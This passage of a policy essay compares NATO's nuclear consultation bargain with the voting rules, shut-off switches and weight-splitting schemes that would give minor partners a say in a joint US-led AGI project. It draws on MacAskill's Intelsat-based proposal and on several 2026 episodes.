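The confusion was useful because each government could believe the version it preferred. A German minister could take comfort in Heusinger's view, and an American president in Taylor's. The best test of how much this mattered is Brosio's 1968 questionnaire, in which he asked directly who would decide. The Americans declined to answer, and no ally left. But allies with nowhere else to go might have tolerated a clear refusal too. Italy had a clear text from 1962 and still wanted more by 1983, so a clear text did not guarantee satisfaction.

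A war would have tested the promise of consultation within days or hours. No such war came for any ally, so there is no case for comparison. The nearest substitutes are exercises, which mostly avoided the difficult part. An American review of one in 1977 found that players tended to "skip over the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" of getting fifteen nations to go to war together. NATO's political authorities took no part in Able Archer 83, an exercise to practise the move to nuclear weapons. The alert of October 1973 was a small real test, which the Americans failed, but the allies stayed in their alliances.

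Luck could have played a large part. If each year carried a 1 per cent chance of a crisis in which NATO had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the chance of no such crisis in sixty years would be 0.99 to the sixtieth power, or 55 per cent. If the yearly chance were 2 per cent, it would be 30 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, and if the weapons helped to prevent a war, the arrangement deserves some of the credit. Even so, the absence of such a crisis for sixty years is very weak evidence about whether the Americans would have consulted their allies in one.

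### France and the lack of a better option

France could build its own bomb instead of settling for consultation. In September 1958 President Charles de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States form a directorate to guide NATO's nuclear strategy. According to Alberque, he also wanted the other two to stay out of a zone of French interests. The Americans refused. De Gaulle began to withdraw from NATO's military structures in 1959, France tested its first bomb in 1960, and in March 1966 he demanded that NATO's headquarters and all foreign troops leave French soil.

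NATO created the NPG nine months later, and France has never attended. France stayed outside even when it agreed with Britain in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces (Kippen 2025, *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*).

A planning committee evidently had little appeal for France, which had its own nuclear weapons and wanted equal standing with the Americans. But Britain also had its own weapons, and it took a permanent seat from the start. Betts thinks both countries built their forces mainly because they still considered themselves great powers, so better consultation would probably not have stopped France from doing so. France also took a smaller risk than West Germany would have, because other NATO armies stood between it and the Soviet forces. Its example shows that an ally with an alternative could do without the seat, but not that the others would have left if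 they could.

The others had been losing alternatives for years. West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons on its territory in 1954, shortly before it joined NATO, according to *The Federal Republic of Germany*, a chapter in a history of NATO's nuclear strategies. Elsewhere the option still looked open in February 1963, when McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made it illegal for every ally that joined to acquire its own bomb. The other drawbacks Betts lists are the expense, the risk of losing American protection, and the years in which an enemy might attack before the weapons were ready.

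Franz Josef Strauss had feared that the treaty would leave West Germany "boxed in", according to the American think tank NIPP (2026). He was right, although the Germans had given up on joint ownership before they signed. One of their conditions for joining was that the American nuclear guarantee continue, so the treaty and the bargain depended on each other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) likewise says that American guarantees, including nuclear sharing, made support for the treaty possible in Cold War Europe.

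Some allies may again have the option of building their own nuclear weapons. IESD (2026), a French research institute, reports that since 2024 people in Poland, the Nordic countries and some German circles have discussed national arsenals, which most of them present as compatible with the NPG. It considers these projects neither coherent nor credible. If one became realistic, an ally's decision to keep only its NPG seat would be much better evidence that consultation satisfied it than anything from the past sixty years.

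### The interest in speed

West Germany provides the best evidence of the shared interest in quick decisions, because it had the strongest claim to a veto. Kieninger calls it the only NATO member certain to be destroyed by its own allies' nuclear weapons. Yet it preferred to leave the decision to Washington, and the suggestion of a veto for the Council in 1968 came from Canada and Britain, which were farther from the front. The Americans therefore never faced a general demand for a veto led by the ally whose goodwill they most needed.

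Being close to the Soviet Union did not always have this effect. Norway shared a border with it and had asked for prior approval in 1960. The Germans were unusual because NATO expected to fight its main battle on their territory, so they would have lost land with every hour of delay.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Best test | West Germany | Allies without American weapons | France | South Korea |
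|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear of war | West Germany, 1966 against 1976 | Yes, until the mid-1970s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power to refuse weapons | Denmark and Norway | Yes | Yes, and they used it | Yes, and it used it | Nothing to refuse since 1991 |
| Status and knowledge from a seat | Belgium | Yes | Some | Declined a seat | Some, since 2023 |
| Vagueness about who decides | The 1968 questionnaire | Yes | Yes | No, it decides alone | Little |
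| No war tested the promise | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No better option | France | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Interest in quick decisions | West Germany | Yes | Not Norway | Does not apply | Unclear |
| Result | | Stayed and asked for more | Stayed | Never joined | Talks continue, but most people want a bomb |

The table covers seven conditions and only a few cases, so it is better at ruling conditions out than at proving them. Some allies stayed although they had no bombs on their soil to refuse, so hosting was not necessary. West Germany stayed when its fear of war returned, so low fear was not necessary. The lack of a better option fits the cases best, because every ally that lacked one stayed, while France, which had one, did not. But that contrast depends on France alone, and its government wanted independence for its own sake.

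The United States has consulted South Korea for three years without basing nuclear weapons there, and South Korean demand for a bomb has persisted, but the growing threat from North Korea may be the reason.

### How scholars explain it

Historians and political scientists have offered three main explanations. The first, from Lutsch, is that consultation gave the allies real reassurance, though he does not claim that they were content. He calls the protected allies "dependencies, or protectorates", for whom American protection is the "least worst option". He also notes that consultations after the Cold War did not persuade the allies that they could trust the Americans without the bombs in Europe.

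Betts sees consultation and sharing as ways of managing dependence, and calls nuclear sharing "only a symbolic compromise between abject dependence and full nuclear independence". His most striking evidence predates the NPG. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found German aircraft on alert, carrying American nuclear bombs, with German pilots in the cockpits. One American enlisted man guarded every one or two planes, with unclear instructions about what to do if the pilots tried to take off. A year earlier a congressman had found a British officer holding both keys to a Thor missile. In 1983 British critics wanted the two-key system restored.

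For a few years, some allies could probably have fired American weapons without permission, which was more control than any later scheme gave them. Betts finds no sign that this control eased European doubts, since hardly anyone outside the military knew about it. The Kennedy administration ended it with tighter custody and coded locks. Reassurance seems to have depended much more on what governments believed and could show their publics than on who could physically launch a weapon. A symbolic arrangement can therefore reassure allies in peacetime.

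Desmaele also describes the bombs as tools of alliance management. Similarly, *The politics of nuclear consultation in NATO, 1965-1980* (Buteux, 1983) examined consultation as a response to problems that NATO had created in the 1950s by basing its plans on nuclear weapons. As Desmaele concedes, however, some allies may simply believe that the bombs deter Russia, which would weaken this explanation.

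The third explanation is that the arrangement worked because it was vague. *No Annihilation Without Representation* concludes that NATO's leaders put political unity in peacetime ahead of a clear procedure, even though this risked chaos in a war. Majnemer agrees that NATO "obfuscated rather than resolved" the conflict between timely release and allied consultation.

These explanations are compatible as accounts of the past, but they imply different responses when allies trust the Americans less. Lutsch would have NATO consult more. Betts thinks symbols can cover the problem only as long as American reliability does not seem to fall further. If vagueness holds the alliance together, asking for firmer rules could itself do harm. Since 2025 the host countries have kept the bombs, but several have also opened nuclear talks with France. They seem to still depend on the United States while seeking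 some protection in case it proves unreliable.

The allies' efforts to manage their dependence on the United States explain most of the record, because they kept their seats while asking for more, and the host countries kept the bombs while doubting their military value. Reassurance better explains why von Hassel pressed less hard in the spring of 1966, after the Americans had begun to discuss their weapons and targets with him in detail.

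### Design and luck

American officials designed the committee and deliberately kept the rules for nuclear use vague. The treaty was also deliberate, although the superpowers negotiated it separately. The allies' power to refuse nuclear weapons on their soil was only partly designed. NATO's 1957 plan for storing warheads required each host's agreement, but any government could have kept foreign weapons out even without the plan.

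The other conditions arose largely from circumstance. Fear of war fell after the crises over Berlin and Cuba passed, and no later crisis forced NATO to decide on nuclear use. The Germans cared about speed because the front line ran through Germany. The lasting presence of American troops may have mattered more than any of the seven conditions, but it was not the original plan either. Eisenhower had wanted the Europeans to take over the main burden of their own defence.

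The designed parts of the arrangement are all still in place, but the circumstances have changed. War has returned to Europe, and the front line has moved east, away from the countries that store the bombs. President Trump has announced that he plans to remove 5,000 American troops from Germany, according to Kritik Bakış's *Trump Wants NATO Allies to Step Up. Can France Lead the Way?* That cut is far smaller than the one that led Park to seek a bomb in 1971, but larger withdrawals would show how much of the allies' patience had depended on the troops.

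## What minor partners would get in a joint AGI project

Partners in a joint AGI project would have to decide how much say to accept before AGI existed, whereas the NATO allies were deciding about weapons the United States had already built. Researchers have published several designs for such a project. The most detailed is the philosopher William MacAskill's. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that the United States and eight allies found an organisation to build AGI and own the result. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. MacAskill gives percentages, so it is possible to work out what a small founding member could do.

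### Why anyone proposes one

MacAskill worries that AGI could give one country, or the few people running it, enough power to set up a dictatorship. He thinks a group of democracies would be safer than any one of them, because each member would demand checks on the others and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so most members of a group are unlikely to want that. If each leader independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five out of nine did would be less than one in a thousand. But this reasoning applies only to decisions made by a majority of members, and in MacAskill's design Washington makes most decisions alone.

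His other reason is that the project could slow down if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, which he calls an intelligence explosion. With more money and chips than any rival, it could do so without being overtaken, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Members would therefore agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission.

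MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind its competitors. It would also be harder to keep secrets with more countries involved. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to AI speeding up its own development only modestly. He also thinks it likelier that companies will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought does not plan to take the research further. MacAskill calls his specifics "almost certainly off-base", so the plan is more useful as a worked example than as a forecast.

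He expects the United States to join because it could share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also press it to join. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that ASML makes there, which chipmakers cannot currently replace. The smaller countries would join because the likely alternative is an American AGI over which they have no control.

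### What a small founder would own

Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes the most advanced chips, because he wants China to be able to join later.

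The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, an average of 1.9 per cent each. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train very large models without permission. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

MacAskill does not divide the 15 per cent among the eight countries. The division matters because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. Equal shares would give all eight a seat. If they invested in proportion to their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 per cent and no seat, and the Netherlands would be close to the 1 per cent threshold.

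MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight minor partners would owe $150 billion of that, or about $19 billion each. In return they would get a share of the profits, the right to buy the best chips, and votes.

Countries in good standing would get a smaller stake without paying. Half of their 10 per cent would be divided by population, so if every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent, nearly half the stake an average small founder would pay for. But the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so India might get the money without a vote.

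### What the votes could stop

Most decisions would need a simple majority. With 52 per cent of the votes, the American government could make these decisions alone, and the other members could not pass or block them even if they all voted together.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The Americans would therefore need five of their eight partners, and any four partners could block a decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four chip-supplying countries, which would also have the most to withhold.

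No small founder could block anything alone under this rule. Suppose each partner independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to an American proposal, as in the earlier example about NATO. There is then a 99.5 per cent chance that at least five of the eight agree, but only a 43 per cent chance that all eight do. A single partner's vote would decide the matter only if exactly four of the other seven agreed, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent if every partner were as likely to refuse as to agree.

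The partners would have at most negative control, meaning they might block decisions but could never make the project do something the American government opposed. The United States would hold more than a third of the votes, enough to veto any major decision, including a decision to enforce the agreement. If it broke the rules, the partners could not win a vote to enforce them.

The other major decisions listed in the draft treaty include choosing the company that would build the AI, limiting the values and rules its developers give it, deciding when to deploy a model, and releasing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The project's safety policy would also need two-thirds of the votes.

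The list includes neither the start of a training run nor a pause. It is also unclear whether "deploy" covers a model that the project uses only for its own research. If it does not, the Americans could use a powerful new model to build its successor without asking anyone. MacAskill most wants the ability to slow down at that stage, so a careful small founder would ask to add internal use to the list.

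### Whose shares count

Companies and individuals could own equity but could not vote, so the American share of the votes could exceed the American share of the equity. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes cast, or 67.5 per cent. That is just enough for a two-thirds majority, and would leave the founders' rule as the only remaining check.

The draft treaty does not settle whether the organisation would rescale the votes in this way. It gives each member a vote share "in proportion to equity" and requires a two-thirds vote share for major decisions. The difference between the readings is large:

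| Who votes | What the United States needs for two-thirds | Power of the small founders, by votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Governments buy the whole 23 per cent | 14.7 of the other 48 points | Too few votes to block |
| Companies buy it; votes rescaled | Nothing more | None |
| Companies buy it; votes not rescaled | 14.7 of the other 25 points | Six with equal shares can block |
| Companies buy it; votes not rescaled; countries in good standing do not vote | 14.7 of the other 15 points | One with an average share can block |

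A small founder could therefore have either no say or a veto of its own, depending on a drafting detail. The rescaled majority is also very thin, since the American share would fall below two-thirds if governments bought more than one of the 23 points.

However, the 23 points would be sold in stages, so early on most of them might belong to nobody. The Americans might then have their two-thirds while the members were choosing a company and setting the limits on what it built.

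This would matter less if the founders' rule were secure, but it appears only in MacAskill's proposal, not in the draft treaty that follows. He probably left it out by mistake, since he writes that the most important decisions would put "meaningful constraints on US power". But governments would be signing only the treaty. Under the draft, with rescaled votes, the American government could make even the major decisions alone.

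### Switches and data centres

Votes would not help much if the American government took over the computers once it had AGI. MacAskill's plan has physical checks against this. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, though they would own only 15 per cent of the equity. The data centres would have shut-off switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could access.

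MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand would have more power than any vote would give it, because it could stop the project at any time, even over an ordinary decision that the Americans were entitled to make. A founder that had lost a vote could threaten to use the switch, and an outsider who blackmailed or hacked one government could shut the project down. If several founders had to act together, a small one would again depend on finding allies.

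He thinks the United States might well refuse the switches. His fallback, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own at any time. If the eight partners split their half of the computing power equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the total. One partner could do little more than protest at its own expense. All eight together could destroy half, but the Americans would still have the other half, which might be enough if AGI already existed.

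*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a shutdown switch that several countries would have to use together. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. If there were eight partners and the minimum were three messages, six partners would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. The Americans could not prevent this by cutting the cables, because a missing message would count towards a shutdown. They might still be able to remove the device that checks the messages, since the data centres would be on their soil. Under NATO's dual-key arrangement, too, the value of a key depended on how well the weapon was guarded.

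### Splitting the weights

If technically feasible, MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of them, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing.

The technique hides a secret number in a curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a curve of the fifth degree. The project could choose a fifth-degree curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key to the encrypted weights, then give each founder a different point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five could learn nothing about the key, because every possible key matches some curve through their five points.

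The split lets any four founders block access to the weights without relying on American goodwill, at least while the weights are in storage. But the weights have to be decrypted to run the model, and whoever controls the building where it runs might then be able to copy them, unless the chips prevent this. The split would therefore protect the partners better against theft of stored files than against a takeover of a working data centre, which is the danger MacAskill had in mind.

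The scheme also treats every founder's point alike, so six of the eight partners could decrypt the weights without the United States. That would give them a form of positive control beyond anything they could win in a vote. MacAskill does not discuss this. American negotiators would probably notice, and could ask for a version in which no group can recover the key without the United States. Four founders could still block decryption under that version.

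### How the satellite precedent worked

MacAskill based his voting rules on a real agreement, Intelsat. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. President Kennedy wanted a victory in the space race, and his officials wanted to win influence in developing countries, which a purely American system would have made harder. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best deal they could get.

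Under the agreement of August 1964, the United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes. Newcomers could never hold more than 17 per cent between them, and Forethought reports that this kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Forethought's exact starting figure of 60.1 per cent does not quite match that minimum, because reducing it by 17 per cent gives 49.9 per cent. A starting share of about 61 per cent would match.

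The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) had its governing committee try for unanimity and, if that failed, decide by majority vote. On fourteen matters, including budgets, prices and the choice of satellite, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States, as the largest member, therefore needed about 31 per cent of everyone else's votes. MacAskill's two-thirds rule would require almost the same proportion, 14.7 out of 48, if governments hold all the equity.

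Some of the allies' blocking power expired after sixty days. If the committee had not agreed by then on the type of satellite, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could eventually overrule a united Europe but still needed some allies' votes. MacAskill's founders' rule has no time limit, so it would protect partners better.

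The 1964 agreement gave small members two other advantages that MacAskill's draft treaty lacks. Countries with less than 1.5 per cent of the votes could combine to send one representative to the committee, and the committee could not meet unless the members present had at least 8.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. The draft treaty also has no procedure for leaving, whereas any government could withdraw from the 1964 agreement on three months' notice, after settling its debts.

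Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously. That may mean the Americans took allied views seriously, or that the allies did not fight when they expected to lose.

The allies' biggest gain came later. In return for accepting American control at first, they got a promise to negotiate permanent terms. American negotiators expected those terms to be worse for the United States and tried to delay them for as long as possible. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much Americans used the satellites. By 1979 the American company that had managed the system had also lost that role.

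MacAskill's proposal makes the same promise. Its terms would be temporary, and the members would agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But the allies of the 1960s could safely wait because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the Americans may be less willing to give up influence later if their lead in AI is growing. If AGI helped them make their own chips and replace foreign researchers, they would need the allies less by the time talks began. A small founder would do better to get its permanent terms at the start, or at least a deadline for agreeing on them that came before AGI.

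### Three other designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield imagines a partnership among the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies that gives the allies much less. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions, and thinks each would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the American government would decide and the allies would be "notified and consulted". The computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

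He compares his AI partnership to the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped pay for. They received access according to their contributions, while the Americans got the aircraft's advanced capabilities first. The AI partners could still object, and could leave if the Americans ignored them. He thinks this would force Washington to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. That depends on how much the project still needed their chips, researchers and electricity, and their leaving would hurt the Americans less after the most important training runs.

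Bostrom would have one or more companies, rather than an intergovernmental project, develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies. He considers this close to the present situation and therefore quicker to arrange than a treaty. Foreign governments could buy perhaps up to 20 per cent each. They could also regulate the products sold in their own countries and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory.

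A partner with a large shareholding might still have little voting power. Bostrom gives the example of a company with ordinary shares that carry one vote each and special shares, perhaps for founders, that carry 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were special, a government that owned 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and would prefer votes to be widely spread.

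The American government could ban a US-based company's products or halt its development of new models by law, without owning any shares. Bostrom proposes that the government promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. He hopes that rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would hold it to that promise, since they would lose money too. A small country would be relying on these American investors, which is a real safeguard for its profits but a weaker one for its say over what the company builds.

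The remaining design leaves out the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, addresses countries with strong AI research but too little computing power to compete alone. It argues that these countries now face a choice between "dependency" on American or Chinese systems and the "weakness" of using AI less, but that they could build advanced models of their own by pooling computers, data and researchers.

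Members of this project would not face an American majority, but it is unclear how they would share power among themselves. The blueprint calls for quick decisions, oversight by the member governments and considerable freedom for the project's managers. It sets no voting rule and leaves the rest to the founders. A small member might get an equal vote, or France and Germany might make the decisions.

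The project might also be unable to keep up. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues argue that clever methods can make up for some of the gap, and they project that a leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028, which several governments could afford together. MacAskill's trillion-dollar training run would be much harder to afford.

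Even a project that could not match the Americans would help small countries negotiate with them. MacAskill lists a rival "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that challenged Boeing, among the threats that could persuade Washington to share control. But the blueprint acknowledges that the project would need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so the American government might be able to stop it by blocking their export.

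## Where the nuclear precedent fits a joint AGI project and where it does not

NATO's nuclear bargain lasted under seven conditions, including a fading fear of war, the host countries' power to refuse weapons and the lack of a better option. It can help predict the behavior of minor partners in an AGI project only if those conditions would also hold for them.

The comparison is worth making because many of the same governments would be involved. Of the eight small founders in MacAskill's plan, Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have seats in the NPG, and Australia, Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection. They would again be bargaining with the United States, and most of them have long settled for less say than they asked for.

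### Objections to nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such lessons point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects with one purpose, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Governments built the bomb, but private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers like that which followed Hiroshima.

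Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not much alike. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and examples of schemes that failed. They can also point out that governments once seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, which makes bold proposals for AI easier to raise. Hatz also counts it as a finding if a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

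This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it sets a low bar, since even a bad fit counts as a success. The sample also probably under-represents writers who thought the comparison useless, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case.

Many critics were addressing other proposals, such as inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or arms control between rivals. An outside inspector may never find hidden software, but a partner in a joint project could have its own staff inside. Hatz sorts the literature into four topics, and consultation between allies is not one of them, so applying NATO's experience to a joint project is mostly inference. The objections about speed, private companies and easily copied software still apply.

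### Dependence on American models

In June 2026 the American government showed how much its allies depended on American AI. Anthropic, an American company, had released its Fable 5 model to the public and given selected organisations Mythos 5, a stronger model that is very good at finding software flaws. On 12 June, after researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), NATO was among the organisations that lost access without notice. The White House told British officials there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

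The order lasted eighteen days. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, and the administration lifted the controls on 30 June. More than 100 American and allied experts had asked for this in an open letter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It is hard to tell whether allied complaints made any difference, because Anthropic was fixing the technical problem at the same time. The Commerce Department kept the power to cut off access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

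The allies complained but kept working with the United States, much as NATO's members had after the alert of 1973. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the cutoff a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Yet in late June, with the models still off, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI hardware. A.J. Bhadelia, an executive at the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't".

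These governments were customers of an American company, not founding members of a joint project with votes in its decisions, so the episode is only indirect evidence. But it suggests that they would tolerate a lot before leaving such a project.

Partners in a joint AGI project would also have alternatives that NATO's members lacked. The German Marshall Fund notes that the best Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in some capabilities, though they expected security agencies to press against the release of stronger ones. A partner that left the project could still have fairly good AI, whereas no NATO ally could have found a slightly weaker American guarantee elsewhere. A partner would therefore lose less by leaving, unless AGI gave its owner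 an advantage that no slightly weaker model could match.

US troops probably did a lot to reassure NATO allies, and withdrawing the troops would have taken months. Access to Fable 5, by contrast, ended almost at once. MacAskill's plan to put half the project's computers in partner countries would give those countries something the Americans could not remove so quickly.

### Speed, and harm that crosses borders

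West Germany left the nuclear decision to Washington partly because a slow one would have cost it territory. Minor partners in an AGI project might not share that interest in speed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the race pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

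A partner that agreed with Kreps could leave decisions to the Americans, but one that agreed with Brundage would want a veto, and it might change its mind with each new model's test results. Fear of war in Europe also faded for about a decade after the early 1960s, while partners' fear of AI would more likely grow as models became more capable.

NATO gave special weight to the views of countries where a nuclear weapon would be launched or used. That rule made sense because the blast and the likely retaliation would fall on particular places. But an AI model running on computers in Texas could help criminals attack Dutch banks, so almost any partner could claim to be among the most affected, even if it hosted no part of the project.

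Hosting one of the project's data centres would still carry some local risk. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. A host country could then become a target, much as the hosts of American missiles were.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

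On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that AI labs began talks with the US government in the summer. They spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of other countries, and to the government's AI testing centre. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of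 them did.

Britain learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December, the day after the NSA's public warning, Ollie Whitehouse, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. But he referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that after the American warning the European Commission said it shared the concern, and German officials did not rule out shortening their deadlines for replacing the encryption. It is not clear whether the Commission or the German officials had advance notice.

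The companies knew first, then the American government, then Britain, and some other allies may have learned only when the public did. Whitehouse's answers suggest that the Americans informed Britain without giving it much say over what to publish. That is an inference from one press briefing, and the British may have had more influence than he could discuss.

A seat in a joint project could be very valuable in such a case. A partner with staff on the testing team would have learned of the weaknesses months before the public and could have started replacing its own encryption. It would also have had a status that most allies lacked. Partners would probably join an AGI project for the same reasons that Italy and the Netherlands joined the NPG.

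However, the leader would have more reason to keep secrets than the Americans had in the NPG, especially about the discoveries its partners most wanted to hear about. McNamara could explain to von Hassel how the Americans chose their targets without giving West Germany any power to strike them. But telling a partner exactly how to break a form of encryption would let it do so, and would give spies another place to steal the method from. American intelligence officials already fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to Constantin.

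Constantin also relays that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the American government already has some negative control over the companies' models and can use it without telling its allies. If a joint project contracted its work out to companies, a government joining it would want those companies to report to it directly as well as through Washington.

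### What partners could withhold

The NATO hosts' power to refuse warheads has several counterparts in AI. Countries that supply the chip industry could refuse to join export controls on advanced AI, which the German Marshall Fund argues could not work credibly without them. Partners could also refuse sites for data centres or try to stop their citizens from working on the project. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the partners' power to withhold researchers, because it includes people who now work in America, whom their home governments could not easily call back.

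In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill argues that such threats might not need to be very credible to bring the Americans in, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. This plausibly explains how a project might start, but it is less clear that the same threats would help a partner in a later dispute.

A partner that withheld chip-making machines would be using a slow form of pressure against a decision that might take days. NATO took years to prepare and station new missiles, so the Dutch could affect the plan by postponing their own decision for two years. Withholding the machines would slow the production of future chips but would not affect a model that the project had already trained. This point about timing is an inference from the NATO record, not an argument that MacAskill or the German Marshall Fund makes.

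The pressure might also weaken as AI made the Americans less dependent on foreign chips and researchers, whereas NATO always needed somewhere in Europe to put its weapons. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, gives a reason to doubt that the lead would grow so large. He cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas would leak even under wartime secrecy and rivals would stay close behind. A leader with close rivals would still want its partners' money and machines.

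In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them, so even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the Americans would still have to worry about Russia and China and would have some use for allies. But nuclear deterrence would give the minor partners little protection against the United States, because Britain is the only one of the eight that has nuclear weapons.

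### Decisions that keep coming

No NATO ally ever found out whether an American president would consult it before firing a nuclear weapon, but partners in an AGI project would find out within months how much their advice counted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project run by the US government alone. They include regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and further reports whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. A board would have binding authority over matters such as training new models.

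Another report would be due each time effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, rose by a set factor. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI was using a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If the project increased its effective compute a hundredfold, the twofold rule would trigger six reports and the sixfold rule two. Between reports, managers would keep deciding who could use each model and for what.

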